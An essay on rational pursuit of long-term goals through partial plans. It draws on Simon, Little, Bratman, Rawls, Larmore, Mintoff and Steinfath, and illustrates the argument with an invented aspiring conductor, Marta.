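# Pursuing long-term goals without a full plan: long-term aims, medium-term strategies and local action

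## Three levels of purposive action

Long-term purposive action is the pursuit of an aim that takes years to reach and that no single decision can secure. For example, a student may set out to become a surgeon, or a government may try to end its country's dependence on imported oil. Few people or governments start with a full plan for reaching such an aim. They know roughly what they want, choose an approach for the next few years and make the remaining decisions as they arise. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked when this is reasonable and why it sometimes leads to outcomes people never wanted.

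### The single choice

Most formal theory of rational decision starts from a much smaller problem, such as buying a car. The standard advice for the buyer is to maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to given ends. The buyer lists the possible outcomes *x* of an option *P*, gives each one a probability *p* and a number *u*(*x*), its utility, for how much she wants it, and adds up the products:

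$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

She then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap used car has an 80% chance of running well, which is worth 100 to her, and a 20% chance of needing a new engine, which is worth 20. A more expensive car under warranty has a 95% chance of running well, worth 80 after she pays the higher price, and a 5% chance of trouble, worth 40. The used car scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 and the warranted car 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78, so she chooses the used car. A more cautious buyer might use the maximin rule, under which she compares only the worst outcomes, and choose the warranted car because its worst outcome is worth 40 and the used car's is worth 20.

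The numbers are convenient, but they also have a theoretical basis, which Gregory Wheeler reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* (2024). If a person can rank all her options consistently, regards none as infinitely better than another, and never reverses a ranking because both options are mixed with the same third one, then there is a utility function with which the formula ranks her options exactly as she does.

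To do all this, the buyer has to know her options, the possible outcomes of each, how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter to her. For a car, she can get a rough idea of this in an afternoon.

### Goals, strategies and opportunities

In *Rationality over the long term*, a 2015 post on his blog Understanding Society, the philosopher Daniel Little asks what rationality means when the purpose is as large as Napoleon's ambitions, Lincoln's war for the Union or the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer's decision to actively oppose the Nazis. Little answers that such an agent has a few guiding goals, which serve as landmarks. The agent surveys the medium term for available actions and possible changes, and makes a plan for those circumstances. When an unforeseen opportunity appears, the agent takes it without a blueprint, as Odysseus did.

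In this report, a long-term goal is an aim that guides an agent over years and that no single action can achieve. A medium-term strategy is a policy or partial plan for the foreseeable future that the agent adopts to serve a long-term goal. Local action is what the agent does in response to present opportunities and obstacles.

Marta, an invented example, is 22 and plays the piano well. Her long-term goal is to become the conductor of a professional orchestra, though she has no idea which one or in which decade. Her medium-term strategy, for the next three years, is to spend as many hours as she can in front of live players. She will work as a rehearsal pianist at an opera house, where she can watch conductors every day and occasionally stand in for one, and she will also run a small student ensemble. Then the director of a local choir breaks a wrist, and someone asks Marta to take that evening's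 rehearsal. Her strategy doesn't include this, but she agrees within a minute because it is obviously the sort of thing she is looking for.

Marta reasons about different questions at each level. At the level of the goal, she can ask why she wants it and whether it fits with the other things she cares about. Conductors travel for much of the year, but her father is ill and she wants to live near him. This is what Little calls goal deliberation. The expected-utility rule doesn't help her much here, because it takes her utilities as given, and she is still trying to find out how much each of these things matters to her.

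Her strategy raises questions of cause and effect, such as whether rehearsal pianists go on to conduct or orchestras mostly hire competition winners, and whether the opera house will still have its subsidy in two years. She can be factually wrong about these things, and she can use evidence to correct her mistakes.

In local action she chooses from a handful of options, much as the car buyer does, but the value of each option now depends partly on where it leaves her. Suppose a cruise line offers her six months of work as a pianist. The job pays much more than the opera house, but she turns it down because she would do no conducting during those months. Little counts the discipline to forgo a short-term gain among the requirements of long-term rationality. He contrasts it with evolution by natural selection, which is myopic because possible benefits a thousand generations later do not help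 a harmful trait spread now.

Little presents the scheme in a short blog post as a simple way of characterising purposive action, and does not test it. He also leaves open whether rationality requires nested plans, from the global to the local, or whether people build their lives from the materials at hand and reason only about the piece in front of them. He considers Michael Bratman, known for a theory of planning, the philosopher who has thought most deeply about long-term rational action in general. *Life planning as navigational guide rather than existential blueprint* (Carrigan, 2016) quotes Little's later image of a person steering by compass.

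Little argues in the post that rational choice theory cannot be a complete account of rationality over the long term, because deliberating about goals, working out consequences and choosing among discrete options are all parts of acting rationally, and none reduces to another. A decision theorist could reply that a life is one very large option, so a person could list every possible series of choices, value each series as a whole, and pick the best. In principle, that would combine strategy and local action in a single calculation, even if it left the goals to be examined separately.

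### Why the full plan is out of reach

The best-known argument that nobody can carry out that calculation is Herbert Simon's. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that the classical theory requires an agent to have a definite value for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all outcomes, and either certainty or definite probabilities about which outcome will follow from each act. He found no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted to replace the classical theory's account with a kind of rationality compatible with the information and computing power that people actually have, which he soon named bounded rationality.

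Chess shows how quickly the number of possible plans grows. The rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, yet Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two such positions, he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. He checked the opponent's replies and tried another move if one of them spoiled the first. This cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each position. The experiment was rough, with only two positions and one player, but the gap between the figures is so wide that precision hardly matters. A career allows even more possibilities. If Marta faces ten yes-or-no decisions a year for twenty years, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible series of answers, not counting what other people might do.

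Looking for a good move instead of the best one is an example of satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, then examines options as they turn up and takes the first that meets it. Simon's example is a house sale in which offers arrive over a series of days. To get the highest expected price, the seller should refuse any offer below what she can expect to receive by waiting, but to calculate that figure she needs the probability of every offer on every later day. A satisficing seller starts with a fairly high acceptance price and adjusts it up or down in response to the offers she receives, until one meets it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) generalizes that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

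Economists have often answered that satisficing is a form of optimising once the cost of searching is counted, and Wheeler notes that treating bounded rationality as maximisation under constraints remains commonplace in economics. Simon partly agreed, and had himself shown that the two are formally equivalent in the case of selling a house. But he objected that the seller would then have to estimate the marginal costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complex for her. That seems right for Marta, who cannot estimate what she would lose or gain by spending another month looking for a better teacher.

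When today's pay-off depends on yesterday's choice, optimising means selecting a strategy for the whole sequence at the start, which quickly exceeds anyone's capacity. Simon suggested a middle ground, close to what people with long-term goals seem to do. The agent can score each step on its immediate pay-off and on the position in which it leaves her for later. The cruise contract scores well on pay-off but badly on position. In practice, the agent has to guess the value of a position, because calculating it exactly would require her to extend her strategy beyond the point where she had stopped looking ahead.

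Another device is to replace an abstract goal with a subgoal whose achievement people can observe and measure. Simon encountered this device and its drawback in 1934–5, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Neither could measure how much a dollar spent his way furthered the shared aim, so each judged by the subordinate goal he could see. Marta does something similar when she counts hours in front of players. She cannot measure her progress towards a podium, and her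 hours can go up without any such progress.

Besides computation, a full plan needs knowledge that agents don't have. Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility to cases without objective odds, thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, whereas in a large world one cannot cross some bridges until one comes to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern economists have dropped this restriction and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose everywhere. He also denies that more computing power would solve the problem, since nobody thinks Newton should have considered that velocities near the speed of light might not simply add up.

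Marta might have foreseen that a conductor would fall ill some day, but she could hardly have known whom she would meet at that rehearsal, or that she would come away preferring choirs to orchestras. Simon observed that nobody knows how well he likes cheese until he has eaten some, and Little makes the broader point that people become different persons by living out their plans. A plan Marta fixed at 22 would serve the tastes she had then, which might later change.

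Leaving choices open can even be an advantage when the future is uncertain. Simon explained the employment contract this way. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary has no great preference about which letters to type, so an agreement that postpones the choice benefits the employer a great deal and barely inconveniences the secretary.

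### Reasonable steps and unwanted outcomes

Little ends his account by suggesting that an agent may be "locally rational at every step and yet globally irrational", because a series of rational choices can lead to an outcome far from the goals that were supposed to guide them. He gives neither an example nor a mechanism.

Each spring, for example, the opera house offers to renew Marta's contract, and the alternative is a badly paid post as assistant conductor in another town. One more year at the piano gives her a secure income and some useful experience and barely affects her chances of becoming a conductor, so she stays. At 37 she is an excellent rehearsal pianist whom no orchestra would consider as a conductor, and she wishes she had left in almost any of the first five springs.

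A step is locally rational if it is reasonable given the agent's aims, beliefs and options at the time. The outcome of a whole series of steps is globally unwanted if it is worse, by the agent's own aims, than the outcome of another series that was open to her. This second definition excludes bad luck. If every orchestra in the country had closed, Marta would have been disappointed whatever she did. "Globally unwanted" is also weaker than Little's "globally irrational", because it describes where she ended up without blaming her reasoning. Whether she reasoned badly is hard to say. Perhaps each renewal was reasonable and the fault lies in having nothing to govern the series, or perhaps the later renewals were mistakes because she should have noticed the pattern by then. Simon's work also suggests that such a series might come about because the agent overestimates how good a position each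 step will leave her in, or because she stays attached to a subgoal that no longer serves the goal.

Overfishing is a better-known problem that looks much like this one. When many boats fish the same waters, each owner keeps all of any extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so they all fish more and the stock collapses. Little derived a parallel result for public goods in *Reasoning about agents*, a 2008 post on Understanding Society. Each person sees that taking part requires some sacrifice and hardly changes the chance of getting the collective good, so they stay out unless a concern for fairness outweighs the sacrifice. In these cases, too, sensible choices add up to a result that everybody regrets. But no single owner could have saved the fish by acting differently, and the usual remedies, such as quotas, work by binding all the owners to a common rule. Marta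 made all the choices herself and could have chosen differently without anyone's agreement.

The problem discussed here is that of a single agent. It also applies to governments and companies to the extent that they act as one agent. The two Milwaukee agencies did so only in part, because they shared a programme but each had its own view of it.

Philosophical argument can clarify what an agent should rationally do at each step, and mathematics can state the exact conditions under which good steps add up to a good overall course of action. Simulations can show how particular planning rules perform in worlds the researcher fully controls, and experiments can show how people actually choose. Researchers can use historical cases to trace goals, strategies and local action over decades, but they cannot rerun history with a different plan.

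## Philosophical arguments about partial plans and life plans

Nobody can fully plan for a distant goal, and Michael Bratman's planning theory is the most developed account of what a partial plan can do. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which Little quotes at length in *Rational life plans*, Bratman gives two reasons why people plan. The first is that thinking takes time, so someone who deliberated only at the moment of acting could not deliberate much. The second is that people have to coordinate with each other and organize their own activities over the day, such as writing a lecture, fetching a library book, attending a committee and collecting a child from school. Since people can't decide everything in advance, they adopt partial plans, which are commitments that settle some questions about the future and leave others for later.

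### What a plan does

In Bratman's sense, a person has a plan only if she has committed herself to it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes a plan from a recipe, which is only a belief about what would work. Marta, the aspiring conductor, may know five ways to get conducting experience but plan to use only one.

Suppose she decides in March to attend a two-week conducting course in another city in August. The decision settles how she will spend those two weeks, so she stops weighing alternatives and starts to plan on being away. For instance, she tells her student ensemble that its summer concert will have to wait until September.

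The decision also requires her to work out the means of carrying it out. She has to find the money for the fee, choose a score to prepare and book a room. She needn't do all this in March, and it would be pointless to pick a train before the timetable is out, but the fee is due in May.

In April a hotel offers her work as a pianist during the same two weeks. She can't do both, so she filters the offer out and declines it without comparing the wages with the value of the course. A job playing at a wedding in July doesn't clash with the course, so she considers it on its merits.

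In June a friend tells Marta about another course that sounds slightly better. Marta does not reconsider her plan. She can always revoke it, and she would reconsider it if her father went into hospital, but she needs more than a passing doubt to do so.

Bratman and colleagues describe three norms that govern plans of this kind:

- Consistency: it should be possible for the agent to carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true.
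- Means-end coherence: as time passes, she must fill in each plan with whatever steps she believes it requires. Marta would violate this norm if she let the May deadline go by and still intended to attend.
- Stability: she should be fairly reluctant to reconsider or abandon a plan, because otherwise it would not save her any thinking.

A partial plan is easier to keep consistent than a detailed one. If someone plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to buy a book with cash that afternoon. But she can plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay, since she also has a credit card.

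The norms apply to plans, not to everything a person wants. Bratman (2017) notes in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that people commonly have ends they know they cannot achieve together. Marta can want both to conduct abroad next year and to spend the year near her father, but she cannot consistently plan to do both.

### The filter and the override

Bratman wrote the 1988 paper with David Israel and Martha Pollack, who worked on artificial intelligence. It describes an architecture for an artificial agent that has to act before it can finish reasoning. The three criticized decision theorists for taking the list of options as given, and most planning programs of the time for working out a complete plan as if the world would not change in the meantime.

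In their design, options come from two components. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each partial plan. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose going to the library or to the bookshop. An opportunity analyser proposes options when a change in the surroundings creates a chance to get something the agent wants or a threat to avoid. In Marta's case, the opportunity analyser would propose options in response to the choir director's broken wrist.

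Each option then goes through a compatibility filter, which checks it against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates only about the options that pass, and adopts the one it chooses as a new intention. The filter is useful only if checking takes much less effort than deliberating. It might, for example, compare only times and places, and reject any option that overlaps with something the agent already intends to do. A filter this crude can be "leaky" and let through options that are incompatible with existing plans, or "clogged" and block options that are compatible.

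With only this filter, the agent would ignore a fire alarm during a meeting. So the design includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent suspends part of a plan and weighs it against an incompatible option. The agent may still decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to an option incompatible with that plan, and bold when it carries on. They use Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to show when each approach works better. Rosie has set out to fix a dead video display by replacing the picture tube, and has brought a new tube with her.

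| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, because the thinking costs more than she gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because she ends up with the same plan |
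| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No, because she misses a cheap improvement |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes, although she installs the inferior tube |

In the last case, Rosie knowingly passes over an option she would have preferred on reflection, and she is right to, because the better tube was not worth the time it would have taken to reflect.

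No designer can build an agent that always knows when to deliberate about an option incompatible with its plans. If an agent deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option every time. In practice, the designer has to balance wasted deliberation against missed chances to improve the plan. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider readily and accept some wasted thought. If the tubes hardly differ, she should seldom reconsider and accept that she will sometimes install the worse one. An agent might also adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation or more sensitive after too many missed chances.

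Suppose Marta receives forty offers over three years that conflict with her plans, and weighing each one properly takes her a day. Two of the offers would each be worth ten days' work to her, and both are among the five in which she would conduct. If she weighs all forty, she spends forty days to gain twenty. If she weighs none, she gains nothing. If she weighs only the five in which she would conduct, she spends five days to gain twenty.

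The third policy works because Marta has taken her override condition from her long-term goal. I think the main thing the architecture adds to the three-level picture is that the goal can stay in the background most of the time, provided it determines which interruptions she takes seriously. The architecture also suggests one way she might end up a 37-year-old rehearsal pianist. If the opera house has become her standing plan and nothing triggers the override, she will turn down the assistant conductor's post every spring without really considering it. The 1988 paper offers only a design and imagined cases, though other researchers have since tested degrees of commitment in simulated agents.

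### Whether plans have any authority

The argument so far is that people with limited time do better if they generally stick to their plans. This supports a general habit, but gives much weaker reason to stick to a plan on a particular occasion. Suppose Marta has a free afternoon in June, the other course really does look better, and she could still get her money back. She has time to reconsider, so it is unclear why she shouldn't. In a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a 2018 collection of Bratman's essays, the philosopher Elijah Millgram compares this problem to an old objection to rule utilitarianism. If the reason for not lying is that a policy of honesty has good results, then someone who refuses to tell a lie that she knows would have good results looks like a rule-worshipper. Similarly, someone who follows a plan when she knows that reconsidering would improve her choice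 looks like a plan-worshipper.

Other philosophers doubt that the norms of planning are distinct practical requirements. One group tries to derive them from requirements on belief. If you intend to do something, you normally believe that you will do it. So if you intend to attend the course but believe that you must pay by May and that you won't, your beliefs contradict each other. On this view, that contradiction is your only fault. Bratman replies that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Someone may then have consistent beliefs but an incoherent course of action, and we would still call her irrational.

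A second group, whom Millgram calls myth theorists, deny that there is any special requirement to take the means to one's ends. They think that what is valuable matters, and that merely having something as an end adds no reason to pursue it. If they are right, Marta loses something worthwhile when she misses the deadline, but she is not also being irrational. The norms would be useful habits with no authority of their own. Sergio Tenenbaum also holds that intentions need no norms of their own, for reasons tied to his account of open-ended aims.

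Bratman later answers that people care about governing their own lives, and that doing so over time involves the connections between earlier and later intentions that plans provide. His central case is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man regards the two values as non-comparable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal either. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision is guided by something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman calls the switch "shuffling" and argues that it makes him less self-governing over time, because his later choice doesn't follow through on the earlier one.

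To explain why following through should matter, Bratman compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts his work to fit the other's. Similarly, when Marta prepares in March for a course in August, she counts on her later self to carry out the intention, and in August she acts to complete what she began. Bratman acknowledges that the comparison is only partial, because her August self can't influence her March self. He thinks building a cathedral over several generations is a closer match.

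He then proposes that people who govern themselves in this way have self-governance over time as one of their ends. This would help to explain willpower. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. She knows that in the evening she will think more glasses worth having, and that she will regret it the next day if she drinks them. In the evening, her end of governing her own life over time can lead her to judge that she should keep the resolution, though other ends may matter more to her.

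The idea that following through on a plan has value could easily justify too much. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone offers you a large reward for forming the intention to drink an unpleasant toxin. You get the reward before the time comes to drink, whether or not you then drink the toxin. On that view, perhaps you should drink it. Bratman thinks not, because you would later regret drinking it, whereas a partygoer who planned to have one glass would not regret keeping to that plan. He counts these later reflections as part of the planned activity.

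People can also keep a plan at one level while changing it at another. Bratman gives the example of a student who keeps his plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. If he has good reason to switch, staying would merely be stubborn. The same applies to long-term goals and medium-term strategies. Marta can give up the opera house and still be carrying out her plan to become a conductor.

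Millgram doubts that many people care about self-governance as much as this argument requires. He points out that readers of romance novels enjoy the thought of being swept away, and that people have children and take jobs under capricious employers, both of which make their lives harder to plan. He also gives the example of a battalion commander who acts on someone else's orders. A commander who fails to take the necessary means is irrational in the same way as a person who fails to carry out her own project, and the explanation should be the same. Yet the commander is not governing himself. Millgram prefers to read Bratman as saying that until someone is coherent about means and ends, there is no fact about where she stands, so the question of what it is rational for her to do does not yet arise. Bratman is wary of such arguments because he allows that a being could be an agent without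 being a planner.

I find the self-governance argument most convincing when the agent has little to lose by keeping to the plan. Sartre's young man has no better reason to leave than to stay, so in his own view he loses nothing by sticking to his first decision, and he avoids doing half of each. The argument is less convincing when the agent now thinks an alternative is better. Unfortunately, many failures of long-term action look like this. Suppose Marta had resolved at 22 to leave the opera house after three years. In the third spring, one more year would look harmless, and she would feel like a plan-worshipper for refusing it.

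### Whether a strategy is a partial plan

So far "plan" and "strategy" have been nearly interchangeable. *Strategy (Part I)*, an article in Philosophy Compass, discusses the simple proposal that something is a strategy if and only if it is a plan.

The proposal faces counterexamples in both directions. Companies and game players sometimes find that what they have been doing amounts to a strategy, although nobody planned it. Management researchers call this an emergent strategy. There are also plans that it would be odd to call strategies, such as a plan to wake up late on Sunday, have brunch with friends and perhaps write a little in the afternoon.

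The article traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "plan". It can mean a state of mind, the commitment that Bratman describes, or it can mean what the commitment is about, as when someone asks "What's the plan?" A strategy is a plan only in the second sense, so it can be the content of a partial plan but not the commitment itself. It represents a sequence or pattern of actions by which an agent might secure some end, and it can exist even if nobody ever adopts or thinks of it. People need a strategy only when a goal looks achievable but not certain and there is more than one way to pursue it. Having brunch, for example, doesn't require one.

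This distinction matters for long-term goals. Suppose Marta had drifted into the opera house because it paid the rent, and a biographer later described those years as her strategy for learning the repertoire. The description might be accurate, but the strategy would not have guided her as plans do in Bratman's theory. It would not have led her to turn down the cruise line or work out its remaining steps. It would have those effects only once she adopted it as a plan.

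*Strategy (Part I)* goes on to ask how partial a good strategy should be. A strategy can fail because it doesn't work or because the people using it can't carry it out. One can put the two together as

$$P(\text{success}) = P(F)\,P(\text{success} \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } F)$$

where *F* means that the agent follows the strategy. Suppose that a detailed ten-year schedule of posts and competitions would give Marta an 80% chance of a conducting career if she followed it, that she has only a 50% chance of following it, and that if she departs from it her chance drops to 10%. Her overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. A looser strategy gives her a 60% chance if she follows it, which she is 90% likely to do, and 40% if she doesn't. That comes to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. The figures are made up, but they show how a strategy that is worse on paper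 can be better for the person who has to use it.

Justin Snedegar, whom the article quotes, adds that detailed plans are more likely to need abandoning when new information arrives. Having to abandon a plan is a problem even for an agent with unlimited powers of thought, if other people are relying on her to do what she said. But she can't act on a plan that is too partial. The right level of detail depends on the case. An expert chess player can use a highly technical strategy that few others would understand, whereas a manager needs one general enough for employees with different training to remember and apply.

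### Planning a whole life

The plans in Bratman's examples mostly cover an evening or a few months. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea of a plan to a whole life. He held that what is good for a person depends on the long-term plan of life that would be most rational for him in reasonably favourable circumstances. On his view, a person is happy when he is carrying out this plan more or less successfully. The plan arranges his activities so that he can satisfy his desires without one interfering with another. It is rational if no other plan would be preferable, all things considered.

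Little objects that Rawls takes desires as fixed and asks for a plan that cannot be improved. On Little's reading, someone in her twenties would have to plan for her nineties. He also sees a conflict between Rawls and Bratman, who thinks that people adopt incomplete plans and fill them in later. Little seems to me unfair on this point, because Rawls explicitly denied that a life plan is a detailed blueprint and expected it to be less specific about later periods, as Holmer Steinfath (2023) points out in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*.

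Rawls's theory is demanding because, as Steinfath explains, it also uses the life plan to test whether a life is good. Even someone who became happy by following his impulses would have a good life only if it matched a plan he would have chosen under ideal conditions of information. Rawls also thought that a person should not care less about a future aim just because it is in the future, and that someone who acts on the best reasons available to him at the time need never reproach himself later. That last claim might comfort Marta at 37, but she still would not have the career she wanted.

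Charles Larmore's article *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999) is the most direct attack on this approach. In a passage quoted by Joe Mintoff (2009), Larmore calls the idea of planning a life "false to the human condition". His main reason is that people form their conception of a good life from past experience, so it is bound to leave out goods they haven't yet encountered. A person without children, for example, may have little idea of the happiness that having them can bring. Larmore adds that being surprised by an unforeseen good is valuable in itself, and that a life in which happiness arrived exactly on schedule would be poorer. He even thinks that people may sometimes be right to reproach themselves for having been prudent.

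Mintoff defends life plans, but he admits that an easy-going man in a stable town, or a woman with a gift for improvisation, may do very well without ever thinking about their life as a whole. But they were lucky to have those circumstances and that talent. Mintoff claims that most people can't count on either and would be unwise to try to live without a plan.

Mintoff's central argument is that the reasons for planning a day also apply to a whole life, where much more is at stake. The things people have to do in a day compete for time, so people decide roughly what matters most and let that guide them, and they would be foolish not to. Mintoff builds his definition of a life plan from the features that Bratman attributes to any plan. A life plan is partial and revocable, leads to further intentions about means, and constrains all of a person's other plans.

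He uses the distinction between motivating and constraining to answer the complaint that you can't plan love. He compares the plan's role to that of a father watching his daughter eat sweets. She eats them because she likes them, not because of her father's concern for her health, but he would step in if she ate too many. Similarly, a person can fall in love for the usual reasons and still be able to stop if the relationship would wreck everything else she cares about. Her love is then subordinate to her plan without being motivated by it.

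Mintoff replies that a person with a revocable plan can still be surprised and change course. He also thinks Larmore overrates surprises. Early in life, a new interest may show someone what to do with her life, but later she may not have time to pursue it properly, and then it mostly reminds her of what she has missed. Mintoff thinks the good itself matters more than the delight of discovering it, so it would have been better to know about it from the start.

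The hardest objection for Mintoff is that young people don't know enough, either about the world or about what they will come to value. He answers that they don't have to rely on their own experience, because a stable society offers ready-made ways of living, such as the common professions and family life, that many people have already tried. Someone can start from one of these, adjust it to suit herself, and have a fair idea of how it will turn out. This answer is reasonable for a person who would be well suited to a life close to one of these, but it helps much less if she wants something that few people around her have wanted. Mintoff limits his conclusion to people who are capable of choosing, have real options and do not face too much instability. When social roles are changing quickly, he says, a wise person can only react to events.

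Life plans also raise a problem about the override. When Marta wonders whether to leave the opera house, she can ask whether her larger goal gives her reason to reconsider. But someone reconsidering a life plan has no larger goal to consult. Mintoff acknowledges in a note that the life plan itself may affect which habits of reconsideration count as reasonable. He suggests relying instead on habits that would normally be useful whatever plan a person had.

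Steinfath criticizes plans less than he criticizes people who see themselves mainly as planners. He accepts that everyone in a modern society needs to plan a good deal. But he argues that a person who always uses the present to make decisions about the future never quite lives in the present. When she reaches one goal, she needs another to give her life a purpose. If she leaves gaps in her plans for the unexpected, as Rawls and Bratman do, she is still trying to control the future, and may lose the relaxed openness to events that a good life needs.

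He instead puts first what he calls ways of being, such as being just or generous, being a good teacher, and loving opera. A person becomes generous gradually, often without noticing, rather than by choosing an end and working out the means. She comes to understand what generosity is only as she acquires it, and she never finishes acquiring it. On this view, a person's ways of being should determine which plans she makes.

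Steinfath is persuasive about how people acquire values, which is a gap in Rawls's account. I am less sure how much his argument counts against partial plans. Bratman allows for general policies that guide more specific plans, and Steinfath admits in a note that these resemble his own "ways of being", though he thinks Bratman makes them too much a matter of choice. A good teacher still has to decide what to teach next term, and Marta might be both a devoted daughter and a devoted musician and still not know where to live.

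### Steering by compass

Little's own alternative, from a series of posts in 2016, keeps the long-term values and drops the fixed destination. In *A fresh approach to life plans*, he considers Miguel, a 20-year-old student who doesn't know how much he will care about income, family or city life in twenty years. Miguel can't find the answers by gathering information, because they don't exist yet. Little suggests that the best people can do may be "guided opportunism", which means taking what seems best from the options available, with a few general values biasing the choice. He likens this to Simon's satisficing. He also suggests looking for what he calls soft landings. Someone who trains as a conductor could also work as a performer, so aiming to conduct is less risky if she would be happy performing.

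In *Deliberation, rationality, and reasoning*, Little compares pursuing long-term goals without a full plan to following a compass instead of a detailed map. *Values, directions, and action* describes a person who forms a rough conception of how she wants to live and what she wants to achieve, then makes choices about education, work, marriage and so on that fit it. From time to time she reviews the conception, and may reword, reprioritize or drop some goals. Little compares her to a sixteenth-century explorer who has no map and doesn't know the destination, but has maxims such as keeping west, avoiding the biggest storms and holding reserves for disasters.

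One can go further and do without a destination at any level. Chess players mostly play this way, trying to improve their position rather than reach a particular final one. People do the same when they make a living room nicer or exercise to be fit, with no particular event in mind. Some spend whole careers this way, for instance teaching the young because a society with educated people is better off. This can be called condition-directedness. The person has a direction and may be very ambitious, but she is improving her situation rather than following a path to a chosen end.

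Condition-directedness depends on being able to tell a better situation from a worse one. Chess players learn to do this over many games, each with a clear result, and even they start to aim at particular positions near the end of a game. A person has only one career, and may wait twenty years to learn whether a step improved her position. Little's traveller, who follows a compass, judges a step by whether it takes her towards something she already values. She therefore needs some view of what she values, but less of a general sense of what makes a position strong.

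In *Rational life plans and the stopping problem* (2020), Little considers whether a more exact rule could help. Suppose a person sees a known number of options one at a time in random order and can't return to one she has passed. To maximise her chance of getting the best one, she should pass over the first 37% and then take the next that is better than all the earlier ones. Little thinks rules like this apply to local action, such as choosing a restaurant along a motorway, but not to goals or strategies, because a person can compare several of these at once. This distinction seems too neat, because the posts that would make Marta's strategies possible come up one at a time. She can compare the strategies in the abstract, but she can't compare the opera house with a job that nobody has advertised yet.

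### When goals conflict

A compass is most useful to a traveller who wants to go in one direction, but Little recognises that people usually want several things. He prefers the life goals of Filippo, who wants satisfying work, good relationships and a decent income, to those of Bruce, who wants only to be rich, and says that Filippo will have to find ways to balance his goals in the moment. Comparing a life with running a company, he adds that there is "no algorithm for balancing" the goods that a company's leaders pursue. The explorer's maxims have the same limitation, because the captain can't both keep west and avoid the biggest storm if that storm is in the west.

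Suppose Marta has two conflicting long-term goals, to conduct and to live near her father while he is ill. She has three offers and scores each out of ten on how well it serves each goal.

| Offer | Conducting | Being near her father |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant conductor in a distant city | 8 | 2 |
| Another year at the opera house | 3 | 9 |
| Six months on a cruise ship | 1 | 1 |

The compass rules out the ship, which is worse than both other offers in both respects. This is useful because many tempting offers are worse than an alternative in every respect. But to choose between the other two, Marta would need to decide how much conducting matters relative to her father. If she gives conducting a weight of *w* and her father 1 − *w*, the assistant's post scores 2 + 6*w* and the opera house 9 − 6*w*, so she should move if *w* is above 7/12, or about 0.58. She may have no idea whether it is,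 and if the two goods are non-comparable, no such weight exists.

In Little's view, this is probably not a common problem in practice, and it is hard to think of examples in which values are both fundamental and impossible to compare. Sartre's young man seems to be one example, and Marta may be another, although she might find on further reflection that she cares more about one thing than the other. Little is right that people can reason about their goals and should do so before giving up. They may find, for instance, that one goal was only a means to something else.

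The compass has a more serious weakness over a series of choices. Suppose Marta takes the post in the distant city. After a year she reviews her values, as Little advises, feels that she has neglected her father and comes home. A year later she notices that her career has stalled and leaves again. Each move follows from honest reflection on something she values. But if an orchestra requires three unbroken years as an assistant, she gets no closer to conducting. She is also away for half of the time her father needs her. She would have served her own aims better by sticking to either course. So regular correction, the compass's great strength when someone learns something new, can do harm when they have learnt nothing and only feel the pull of the other goal.

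A partial plan would help here. Marta could decide to stay within two hours of her father for the next three years, apply for every conducting job in that area, and reconsider only if his health changes or someone offers her an orchestra of her own. This would settle the conflict for a while and let her rule out jobs that are too far away.

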